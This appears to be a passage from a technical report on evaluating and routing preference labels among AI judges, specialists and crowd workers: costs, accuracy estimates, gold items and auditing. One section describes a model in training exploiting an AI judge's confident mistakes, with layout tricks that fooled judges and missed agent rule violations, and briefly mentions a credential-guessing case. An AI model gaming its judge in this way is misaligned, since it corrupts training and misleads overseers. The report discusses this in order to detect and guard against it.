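Criteria can also make the AI judge's task easier. Suppose one answer meets eight of ten criteria and another meets six, and the judge is right on 95% of individual checks. If its errors are independent, the better answer gets the higher score 92% of the time, the two tie 7% of the time, and the worse answer wins about 1%. If the judge makes the same kind of mistake on several criteria, the result will be less reliable.

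Each criterion is a yes-or-no question, so the developer can estimate the judge's skill on it with gold items or a two-answer Dawid–Skene model. This works even for free text and long agent runs. Criteria about tone still need a stated policy first.

Language models can draft criteria for people to correct. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, models wrote a guideline for each pair, and human reviewers rated a sample of 500 guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average. But both specialists and models can miss a criterion that matters. If a list leaves out a dangerous drug interaction, the judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward the wrong answer. To look for such gaps, the developer can have other specialists judge 100 pairs without seeing the criteria, for $3,000. Where their choices differ from the judge's scores, these specialists can explain whether the judge misapplied a criterion or the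 list lacks one.

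## Items that no available labeller can judge

Routing can only choose the best labeller in the pool, and for some items the pool has no expert. Choosing the best labeller was enough in Daniels-Koch and Freedman's robot experiment, where every kind of behaviour had an expert labeller.

Cross-field items need knowledge that no single person has. Suppose a user asks an AI to write an app that calculates children's drug doses and to say whether the app needs a regulator's approval. A doctor can check the dose formula, a programmer the code and a lawyer the approval rules. In the running project, specialists are 90% accurate inside their field and 60% accurate outside it, so a doctor working alone judges all three parts correctly only 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 32% of the time.

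Other items are too hard for any AI judge or anyone the developer can hire. For example, no available labeller can tell which of two untested molecules would make the safer drug.

### When consensus stands in for the truth

A skill model often fails to flag items that no available labeller can judge, because they are usually mixed in with many ordinary ones. Suppose three specialists have an estimated accuracy of 90% from ordinary items, and all three guess on a pair that is beyond them. The majority answer is then right half the time. The model assigns it a 99.9% probability of being right when all three agree, which happens by chance a quarter of the time, and 90% when they split two to one.

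Shared misconceptions do more damage. Suppose a medical guideline has changed, and three doctors each independently pick the outdated answer on 80% of the pairs that depend on it. Any two of them agree on 68% of these pairs, as would two doctors who were right 80% of the time. Because the agreement formula assumes that the pool is better than chance, it estimates their accuracy at 80% instead of 20%. A fourth doctor who knows the new guideline and is right 90% of the time would get an estimated accuracy of 10%, so the model would treat her vote for an answer as evidence against it.

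Some crowdsourcing papers rule out this problem by assumption. Khetan and Oh define the true answer as the one most of the crowd would choose if everyone labelled the item, and Chen and colleagues assume that the majority of the crowd is right. Under either assumption, the outdated guideline counts as correct and the fourth doctor counts as unskilled. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) applies the same idea to AI labellers, using the majority vote of eleven language models as an approximate answer key.

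A much larger panel can still be unanimously wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 exam questions and found 160 on which every model's answer was marked wrong. The answer key was right on most of these. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same option, and in six of those cases the key was wrong or more than one option was right. A developer should therefore recheck a gold item when nearly every labeller gives the same "wrong" answer.

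Labellers' predictions of one another's answers can expose some misconceptions. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) explains that a 60% vote for an answer can be evidence against it if 80% would have voted for it had it been true. The method asks people to predict how others will answer and uses the predictions to estimate the vote shares to expect if each answer were true. The method can't help if nobody's vote depends on the truth.

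### Ruling out wrong options

A specialist who can't name the right answer can often rule out a wrong one. A cardiologist may not know what a patient has but be sure that it isn't heart disease. Researchers call this kind of judgement a complementary label. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use such labels to measure an AI system's accuracy on multiple-choice questions that span several fields. Each of the K options belongs to one field, and the procedure for each question is:

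1. Pick one of the K options at random.
2. Ask the specialist in that option's field whether it is the right answer.
3. If the specialist says yes, record the right answer. If not, record the option as ruled out.
4. Compare the AI system's answer with the record.

Suppose the system's accuracy is A. When it is right, it never picks the ruled-out option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of these. The rate r at which it picks the ruled-out option is therefore

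r = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

and rearranging gives

A = 1 − (K − 1) × r

If there are four options and the system picks the ruled-out option 10% of the time, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 70%. The share of answers that avoid the ruled-out option is higher, at 90%, because some of those answers are still wrong.

The formula is accurate only if every wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time and otherwise always picks the most tempting wrong option. If specialists always ruled out that option, r would be 30% and the formula would give an accuracy of 10%, whereas if they always ruled out an absurd one, it would give 100%. People don't choose evenly when the choice is left to them. In *CLImage* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), crowd workers asked to pick a wrong label for a picture favoured easily recognised things such as pizza, and tended to choose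 animals for pictures of vehicles. The procedure avoids this bias by choosing the option at random, but not if specialists may skip the options they find hard.

Specialists' mistakes also distort measured accuracy. The crowd workers in *CLImage* ruled out the true label in 3% to 5% of cases. If 4% of ruled-out options are right, a system with 70% accuracy appears to have 63%, and one with 90% appears to have 80%. When a specialist confirms a wrong option, measured accuracy is too high instead, because a system with the same misconception counts as right.

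Ruling out an option gives less information than identifying the right answer. Yin and colleagues show that it takes 1 + (K − 2)/A ruled-out options to match the precision of one ordinary label, where K is the number of options per question and A is the accuracy. At 70% accuracy, that is about 4 for questions with four options and 12 for questions with ten.

At $30 per specialist, finding the full answer may be just as economical. With four options, asking specialists in random order until the answer is clear takes an average of 2.25 specialists, or $67.50. If they make no mistakes and the system is right 70% of the time, this estimates the system's accuracy exactly as precisely per dollar as asking one specialist about each question, and the developer also gets a complete answer key. Ruled-out options are most useful when some of the specialists are unavailable.

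**What the experiments found.** No specialists took part. Yin and colleagues generated the labels from existing answer keys and tested small OpenAI models. These are three of the results, with the typical standard error in percentage points:

| Questions | Options | Ordinary labels | Same number of ruled-out options | Both kinds combined | Full answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed academic subjects | 10 | 78.3% ± 2.4 | 77.0% ± 8.0 | 78.0% ± 1.8 | 78.0% |
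| Medical exam | 4 | 92.9% ± 1.5 | 92.7% ± 2.7 | 91.9% ± 1.1 | 92.7% |
| Graduate-level science | 4 | 64.2% ± 4.4 | 59.2% ± 9.4 | 65.1% ± 3.3 | 59.5% |

The first two rows use 300 ordinary labels and the third uses 120. The combined estimates add K − 1 ruled-out options for each ordinary label and give more weight to the more precise source. In a task that sorted a small set of Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, the estimate from ruled-out options alone had a standard error of 16 points, at an accuracy of only about 20%.

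Yin and colleagues also used these labels to guide an automated search for better agent workflows, meaning sequences of prompts and model calls. The resulting workflows beat hand-designed ones on science, mathematics and medical abstracts. Ruling out options therefore provides some useful information for improving a system, but the comparison doesn't show how much a search with full answers would have gained.

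Training on human labels of this kind may be harder than training on synthetic ones. In *CLImage*, one method reached 64% accuracy on pictures when trained with evenly distributed, error-free synthetic labels and 35% when trained with human labels.

Partitioned supervision keeps some cross-field questions in the data, but only those with several options that each belong to one field. It adds nothing for preference pairs, because ruling out one of two answers already identifies the other as the better one. It also requires the specialist for the right option to recognise that it is right, so it doesn't help with questions that no specialist can judge.

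### Splitting an item between specialists

For the dosing app, the developer could have each specialist judge one part. All three judgments would then be right 0.9³ = 73% of the time, compared with 32% for the doctor alone, but would cost $90 instead of $30. According to *Prospect Theory Based Crowdsourcing for Classification in the Presence of Spammers* (2019), crowdsourcing researchers have similarly broken hard questions into simple yes-or-no ones to make mistakes less likely.

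The specialists may still miss a fault in how the parts fit together. The doctor may approve the formula and the programmer may confirm that the code follows it, but neither may notice that the app also applies it to newborns, for whom it is wrong. In the earlier trial, task splitting similarly failed to reveal that an AI tutor was deceptive, because no sub-question covered deception. At least one person should therefore also judge the whole item.

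Splitting cross-field items into parts keeps them in the training data but favours items whose parts can be judged separately. The data would therefore give a reward model few examples of faults in how the parts fit together.

### Asking for evidence that someone can check

A developer can require a model to support its answer with evidence, such as a source for a dose, tests for code, or a formal proof that a program can verify. The labeller then checks the evidence instead of having to know the answer.

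In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, AI judges searched the web when unsure whether a factual answer was right, and gave no verdict if they remained unsure. On one set of questions, with errors limited to 20% of accepted verdicts, searching raised the share of answers that one small judge could settle from 7% to 82%. However, the search results made the judges less certain on 14% to 29% of items.

The judges also settled fewer answers from a stronger model. On questions that required combining several facts, the best judge settled 86% of a small model's answers but 53% of a larger model's. If this pattern holds, the share of answers that need another kind of check will grow as models improve.

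Relying on evidence skews the training data towards facts with published sources and code with tests. The model gets less feedback on advice whose consequences take years to appear, even though users may ask for it just as often.

### Letting labellers abstain

People can often tell when an item is too hard for them to judge. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians mark answers as correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. The two AI judges that agreed best with the physicians did not abstain on any of the 19,000 answers, although their instructions allowed it. A developer therefore can't rely on an AI judge to abstain when an item is too hard for it.

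Paying per answer encourages people to guess. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, propose a bonus that makes skipping the better choice for unsure labellers. The developer sets a confidence threshold T and mixes in gold items. Every right answer to a gold item multiplies the bonus by 1/T, a skip leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. Someone with confidence p expects answering to multiply the bonus by p/T, so answering raises the expected bonus only if p is above T. With T at 75%, a specialist who is 90% sure expects a factor of 1.2 and should answer, while one who is 60% sure expects 0.8 and should skip.

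In preliminary tests with more than 900 worker-task pairs, this rule often cut the error rate by at least half, at the same or lower cost. But the rule is harsh when there are many gold items. A specialist who answers 20 of them with 90% accuracy has only a 12% chance of keeping any bonus. The rule also doesn't stop a labeller with a misconception from answering, because she is confident.

Allowing abstention reduces the number of labels a budget buys, because the buyer also has to pay people who honestly choose "unsure" (*Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option*, 2016). Some workers will answer everything even when they can skip. *Multi-object Classification via Crowdsourcing with a Reject Option* (2016) considers discarding all answers from workers who never skip, but that rule would have removed the two best AI judges in the physicians' study.

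Abstention reduces the share of hard items in the labelled data. If each pair went to one labeller, and labellers abstained at the physicians' median rates, the hardest fifth of the running project's pairs would make up about 18% of the labelled data. When several people judge each item, the developer should record the abstentions as well as the verdicts. Philipp and colleagues formed their consensus only from physicians who gave a verdict, so one physician's verdict could settle an answer even when a colleague had abstained.

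### Leaving items out of training

Chen and colleagues advise setting the most ambiguous items aside when the budget is short. *Omni-Reward* (2025) describes a preference dataset from which 38% of the samples were dropped, including 15% on which the annotators reached no consensus. In the running project, dropping the hardest 2,000 pairs would raise the accuracy of the AI judge's labels from 80% to 85%, but the reward model would learn nothing directly about those pairs.

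Dropping unreliable pairs can help. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), a reward model trained only on pairs classed as robust produced better results in RLHF than one trained on the full dataset. It is less certain whether such a model also works on harder items.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the results of thousands of language models to divide questions from six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, then trained models on one level at a time. Training on the easiest questions mostly helped with neighbouring levels, and large gaps in difficulty sometimes left a model worse than before training. However, these models were trained to answer questions rather than to judge answers, and Kordi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which reward models trained on easy problems also worked on hard ones.

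At least one study found little relation between which items are hard for people and which are hard for language models. Leaving out the items that people can't judge may therefore remove some that are easy for a model and keep others that are hard for it.

A developer can find out whether leaving items out does harm only by testing the finished model on items of the same kind. For cross-field items, 100 test cases with three specialists each would cost $9,000. For items that no one can judge, the developer can't run such a test until an experiment, a proof or later events reveal the answer.

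## Checking a router after it starts

A router that worked in testing can still go wrong in use. Its assignments determine which items each labeller judges, and therefore what evidence the developer gets about that labeller, so an early mistake can prevent the developer from collecting the evidence that would reveal it.

### Skill scores and hard items

So far, the running project's specialists have been equally accurate on easy and hard pairs. Suppose instead that they are right on 92.5% of the easier pairs in their field and 80% of the hardest fifth, which still averages 90%. The router sends them the hardest pairs and leaves the rest to the AI judge:

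| | Easier pairs | Hardest fifth | Score on the pairs they handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 92.5% | 80% | 80% |
| AI judge | 85% | 60% | 85% |

The AI judge gets the higher score, although the specialist is more accurate on both kinds of pair. A router that learned from these scores would start sending hard pairs back to the judge, which gets 40% of them wrong.

The standard safeguard is to assign a random share of items regardless of anyone's score, and to record the chance, a, that each item had of going to the labeller who judged it. The developer then weights each result by 1/a:

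estimated accuracy = (sum of 1/a over right labels) / (sum of 1/a over all labels)

Suppose the router sends specialists 90% of the hardest pairs and a random 5% of the easier ones. They judge 1,440 of 1,800 hard pairs and 370 of 400 easier ones correctly, for a raw score of 82%. With weights of 1.11 for each hard pair and 20 for each easier one, their estimated accuracy across all the pairs is (1,600 + 7,400) / 10,000, or 90%.

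Large weights make the estimate less precise. Its standard error here is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.6 if the 2,200 labels had come from randomly chosen pairs. Weighting can't correct for a kind of item that a labeller never sees, so every labeller needs some chance of getting each kind of item the developer might want to send them. The developer also needs an independent source of correct answers for at least a random sample of the labels.

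### New labellers and changing ones

A new labeller has no record, so a router that always picks the highest score never assigns them any items. A router that drops anyone who gets fewer than four of their first five items right will also lose one in twelve specialists whose true accuracy is 90%, and it will never collect the data to correct the mistake. The random share only partly solves this, because spreading 400 random pairs over 30 specialists gives each only about 13. A developer can start newcomers with the average score for their profession and guarantee them a fixed number of items before their own score counts.

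Labellers who improve with practice make the problem harder. Singla, Hassani and Krause (2017), in *Learning to Use Learners' Advice*, study a system that picks one adviser at a time, and only that adviser gets feedback and learns. The best adviser may start slowly, lose work because of early mistakes, and so get fewer chances to improve. Singla and colleagues prove that no selection rule is guaranteed to catch up with the best adviser unless it coordinates with the advisers.

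The solution lets the system withhold feedback from the chosen adviser on some rounds, so that its choices distort the advisers' learning less. Even then, the total extra loss is greater when advisers are learning than when their skills are fixed. For one typical learning speed, it grows over T rounds as T^(2/3) instead of T^(1/2). Ignoring constants, the loss over 10,000 rounds is 464 instead of 100. The theory fits AI judges that learn from corrections better than it fits people, but it supports giving newcomers more trial items than their early scores seem to justify.

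Established labellers also change as they improve with practice, get tired or lose interest. A developer can give older results less weight, for example by halving a result's weight after every 50 newer checked items. If a labeller's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the estimate will fall to about 85% after 50 more checked items, with a random error of about 3 points. Halving the weight every 20 items would reveal the change sooner but raise the random error to about 5 points. Few specialists produce 50 checked items quickly, so it makes more sense to track a whole profession this way. The random share should include people the router has stopped using, in case they have recovered.

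### Gold items that leak

Gold items lose their value once labellers know the answers. Workers can share the answers, and a language model may have been trained on a public test set. A labeller who is right 60% of the time, but has seen the answers to 40% of the gold items, will score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 76%, so the router will send them more work.

A higher score on old gold items than on new ones is a sign that the old ones have leaked. With 100 of each, a gap of 16 points is about two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The developer should retire gold items regularly and make new ones look like ordinary work. The developer can also choose ordinary items at random after the labels arrive and have other people establish the answers, so there is nothing to leak in advance.

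### Crowd workers who paste in AI answers

Estimates of how many crowd workers use AI vary widely. The best evidence comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers on Prolific with their 712,930 submissions there. The workers had used ChatGPT for only 1% of the submissions, and the rate didn't rise over more than three years. 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted work.

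The 1% could be too low, because most of these workers also used other AI services whose records Sehgal and colleagues didn't have. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, since everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly. The submissions were for research studies, and workers may be more tempted to use AI when judging long AI answers.

AI-written answers appear to be much more common on Amazon Mechanical Turk than on most other platforms. Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) ran a survey about drones and suspected AI-written answers from more than 80% of participants on Mechanical Turk, but fewer than 10% on Prolific. They had only about 50 people per group and inferred AI use from signs such as pasted text. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots appeared to have produced 16% of the Mechanical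 Turk data. The study found very little evidence of AI agents on nearly all other platforms.

Some paid AI trainers also use AI to rate AI outputs. A Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught contractors doing this, but she did not say how many (Tangermann, 2026, *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI*).

Skill-based routing can make this worse by rewarding workers who copy the AI judge. In the running project, an honest crowd worker is right 60% of the time, while one who pastes in the judge's answers is right 80% of the time. The router would prefer the second worker, and the developer would pay $1 for a label that costs $0.02. The pasted label is also useless for checking the judge, because it is wrong whenever the judge is wrong.

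Pasted answers also make the AI judge look better than it is. The judge should agree with honest crowd workers on 56% of pairs, but if a fifth of the labels are pasted, measured agreement rises to 65%. Openly offered help has a similar effect. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators who saw AI suggestions moved their labels towards them, which inflated the model's measured scores.

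AI use is hard to detect when labellers only choose between two answers. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, but Prolific's AI detector covers only open-ended text. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and instructions clearly banning AI. Ordinary attention checks don't help much, because language models can pass them. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowds said they had seen AI-written answers. The most common warning signs were an AI-like style and very fast completion, but only fast completion applies when a labeller just picks an answer.

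Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a test that needs only the choices:

1. The developer gets a language model's answers to the same items and groups the items by those answers.
2. Within each group, the developer measures how often a worker agrees with a colleague about the same item.
3. The developer subtracts how often the worker's answer to one item matches the colleague's answer to a different item in the group.

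Someone who pastes that model's answers gives the same answer throughout a group, so they match another labeller as often on different pairs as on the same pair, and the score is zero. Two honest specialists in the running project would agree on 82% of shared pairs and match on 62% of different pairs in a group, for a score of 0.20. For two honest crowd workers, the rates are 52% and 51%, for a score of 0.01. The test could catch a specialist who pastes, but it would need thousands of shared pairs to catch a crowd worker who does.

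Zhang and colleagues tested the method on real preference data, replacing some workers with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, and others answered at random or usually gave the most common label. The area under the curve for separating honest workers from cheats averaged 0.85, compared with 0.68 for Dawid–Skene skill scores, which became less accurate as the share of GPT-4 copiers grew. The method works best when the developer uses the same model as the cheats. It also gives some honest workers low scores, perhaps because they had difficult items, so a low score is a reason to check the worker more closely rather than to withhold pay.

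Because a few workers do most of the pasting, it helps to combine evidence about each person across projects, as Sehgal and colleagues recommend. Asking people not to use AI is also worth trying. Xu and Malkin found no suspected AI use among the 50 Prolific workers they asked, though the rate on Prolific was already low.

### A new version of the judge, or of the model it judges

A supplier may replace an AI judge with a new version, and the old skill estimates then describe a judge that is no longer in use. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and the judge passes 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. It will pass 68% of the model's answers. The developer can recover the true figure from the two error rates:

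true share right = (share passed − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.48 / 0.6 = 80%

If a new version passes 90% of right answers and still passes 20% of wrong ones, it will pass 76% of the same model's answers. With the old error rates, the formula gives 93%, so the model seems to have improved by 13 points even though it hasn't changed. Error rates can also vary between kinds of item, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) extends this kind of correction to allow for that.

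Newer versions aren't reliably better either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared neighbouring sizes of one model family and successive releases of another on four sets of judgements. Only 2 of the 18 comparisons showed a clear improvement, both between the smallest model and the next size up. None of the nine comparisons between releases did. Developers should therefore keep the same version where possible, and run the old and new judges on the same checked items before switching. They also need to recalibrate the confidence thresholds.

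An unchanged judge can also become less accurate because the answers it judges change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on older, weaker models' solutions to olympiad-style maths problems and tested them on solutions from newer, stronger models. All nine combinations of judge and training method lost accuracy, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Judges trained on the newer solutions instead were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on them. In a feedback pipeline, the model in training produces new kinds of answer every week, so the checked items have to include its latest answers.

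### Mistakes that the judge approves with confidence

The model in training learns to give whatever answers the judge rewards, including those it rewards by mistake. If the judge confidently approves some kind of bad answer, training makes that kind more common, and the router never sends it to a person. This looks like progress, because the judge's average confidence rises and the share of pairs going to people falls.

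In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) show some weaknesses that a model could exploit. They altered answers from four benchmarks and gave them to four AI judges at a time. On three of the benchmarks, they tried changing only the layout, such as by adding blank lines and extra spaces. On two of those three, layout changes disrupted the judges more than wording changes did. They also edited 16 records of AI agents at work so that the agents broke the rules. Claude Opus 4.5 missed the violation in five records, and the other three judges each missed it in two.

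These tests were small, with 10 to 16 original items per benchmark, and the researchers made the changes themselves. The tests don't show a model learning to exploit a judge. Anthropic's credential-guessing case came from faulty training environments rather than from a judge.

People therefore need to check a random sample of the judge's confident verdicts. If a trick affects 2% of them, 150 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one case, and cost $4,500 at $30 each. If specialists are right on 90% of these pairs and the judge on 85%, and their errors are independent, the specialist will be wrong in about four in ten disagreements, so a second specialist should look at each disagreement. When a check finds a trick, the developer can search for similar answers, correct their labels and add some to the gold items. The checks need to continue during training, because the trick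 may only become common later.

### The comparison a router has to pass

A router should beat the alternatives that the same money could buy. For the running project, with errors that are independent between specialists and AI judges, they compare as follows:

| Who judges the 10,000 pairs | Cost | Right |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone, the best affordable single source | $200 | 80% |
| Nine AI judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 | $1,800 | 84% |
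| AI judge, with 2,000 random pairs going to matching specialists | $60,200 | 82% |
| Router whose 2,000 deferrals are half hard pairs | $60,200 | 83.5% |
| Router that defers exactly the hardest 2,000 | $60,200 | 86% |
| Oracle router | $54,200 | 98% |

Comparing a router with random assignment shows how much of its gain comes from simply paying for specialists, and comparing it with the oracle shows how much it could still improve. Even the router that finds every hard pair gains only 4 of the 16 points between random assignment and the oracle. The router that finds half of the hard pairs does better than random assignment but worse than a panel of AI judges that costs a thirtieth as much. A fair comparison also includes the cost of trial items and audits, and tests the router on items that were not used to set its thresholds.

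The number of test items depends on the size of the gain, g, and on the share of items, d, that change between right and wrong when the router replaces the alternative. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about

n = 7.85 × d / g²

The fact-checking router in the 2025 trial scored 1.6 points higher than the AI judge. If the crowd's errors were independent of the judge's on the sentences the router sent to people, the verdicts on 6.6% of all sentences would have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

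| Gain | Items that change | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points (exactly the hardest pairs, against the AI judge alone) | 8.4% | about 180 |
| 1.6 points | 6.6% | about 2,000 |
| 0.4 points | 6.6% | about 32,000 |

A quarter of the gain takes 16 times as many items. The later trial that found a gain of 0.4 points had 952.

The suitable test is McNemar's, which *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* also uses. It counts only the items that exactly one of the two methods gets right. When each item has two possible answers, these are the items on which the methods disagree, so the developer needs an answer key only for those, about 130 of 2,000. If five specialists set each answer, that costs about $20,000 instead of $300,000. The developer can then tell which method is more accurate, but not how accurate either one is.

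### Why an AI judge can't replace most of the checking

Measuring accuracy itself takes a random sample with true answers, and a developer may hope to stretch a small sample with cheap verdicts from an AI judge. A method called prediction-powered inference does this without adding bias:

estimate = judge's average score on the unchecked answers + average of (true score − judge's score) on the checked ones

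In the example with the 80% model, the judge's average is 68%. On the checked answers, true scores average 12 points higher than the judge's, and adding that difference to 68% brings the estimate back to 80%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how much this saves. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones, the judge's verdicts can make each checked answer worth at most

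1 / (1 − ρ²)

checked answers without a judge. When the judge marks answers correctly no more often than the model under test gets them right, but at least half the time, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. The most the judge can do is halve the number of true labels needed, however many verdicts it gives.

This is because a good model makes few mistakes for the judge to find. Out of 100 answers from the 80% model, 20 are wrong. A judge that marks 80% of both right and wrong answers correctly rejects 16 of those 20, but also 16 of the 80 right ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. Here ρ² is 0.26 and each checked answer is worth 1.36 without the judge, so the developer still needs 735 true labels instead of 1,000. Crowd workers who are right 60% of the time would save less than 3% if they replaced the judge.

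In tests on exam questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found gains above a factor of two only when strong models judged a much weaker one. High agreement with the truth isn't enough to avoid the problem. They also prove that a judge can rank models better than itself in exactly reverse order if its answers to two-option questions serve as the key and every model is right wherever the judge is right. The best model then gets the lowest score because it is marked wrong each time it corrects one of the judge's mistakes.

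The limit is looser where judging an answer is much easier than producing it. With a judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, each true label could in principle be worth up to eight true labels used without a judge. For the model that is right 80% of the time, a judge that correctly marks 95% of the right answers and 95% of the wrong ones makes each true label worth 3.7. The proof also assumes that the developer picks the answers to check uniformly at random. Sampling separately from easy and hard groups can do somewhat better, but in Dorner and colleagues' tests the judge still rarely saved more than half the labels for the strongest models. The limit applies to measuring a model's average score, so an AI judge's labels may be worth far more than this for training.
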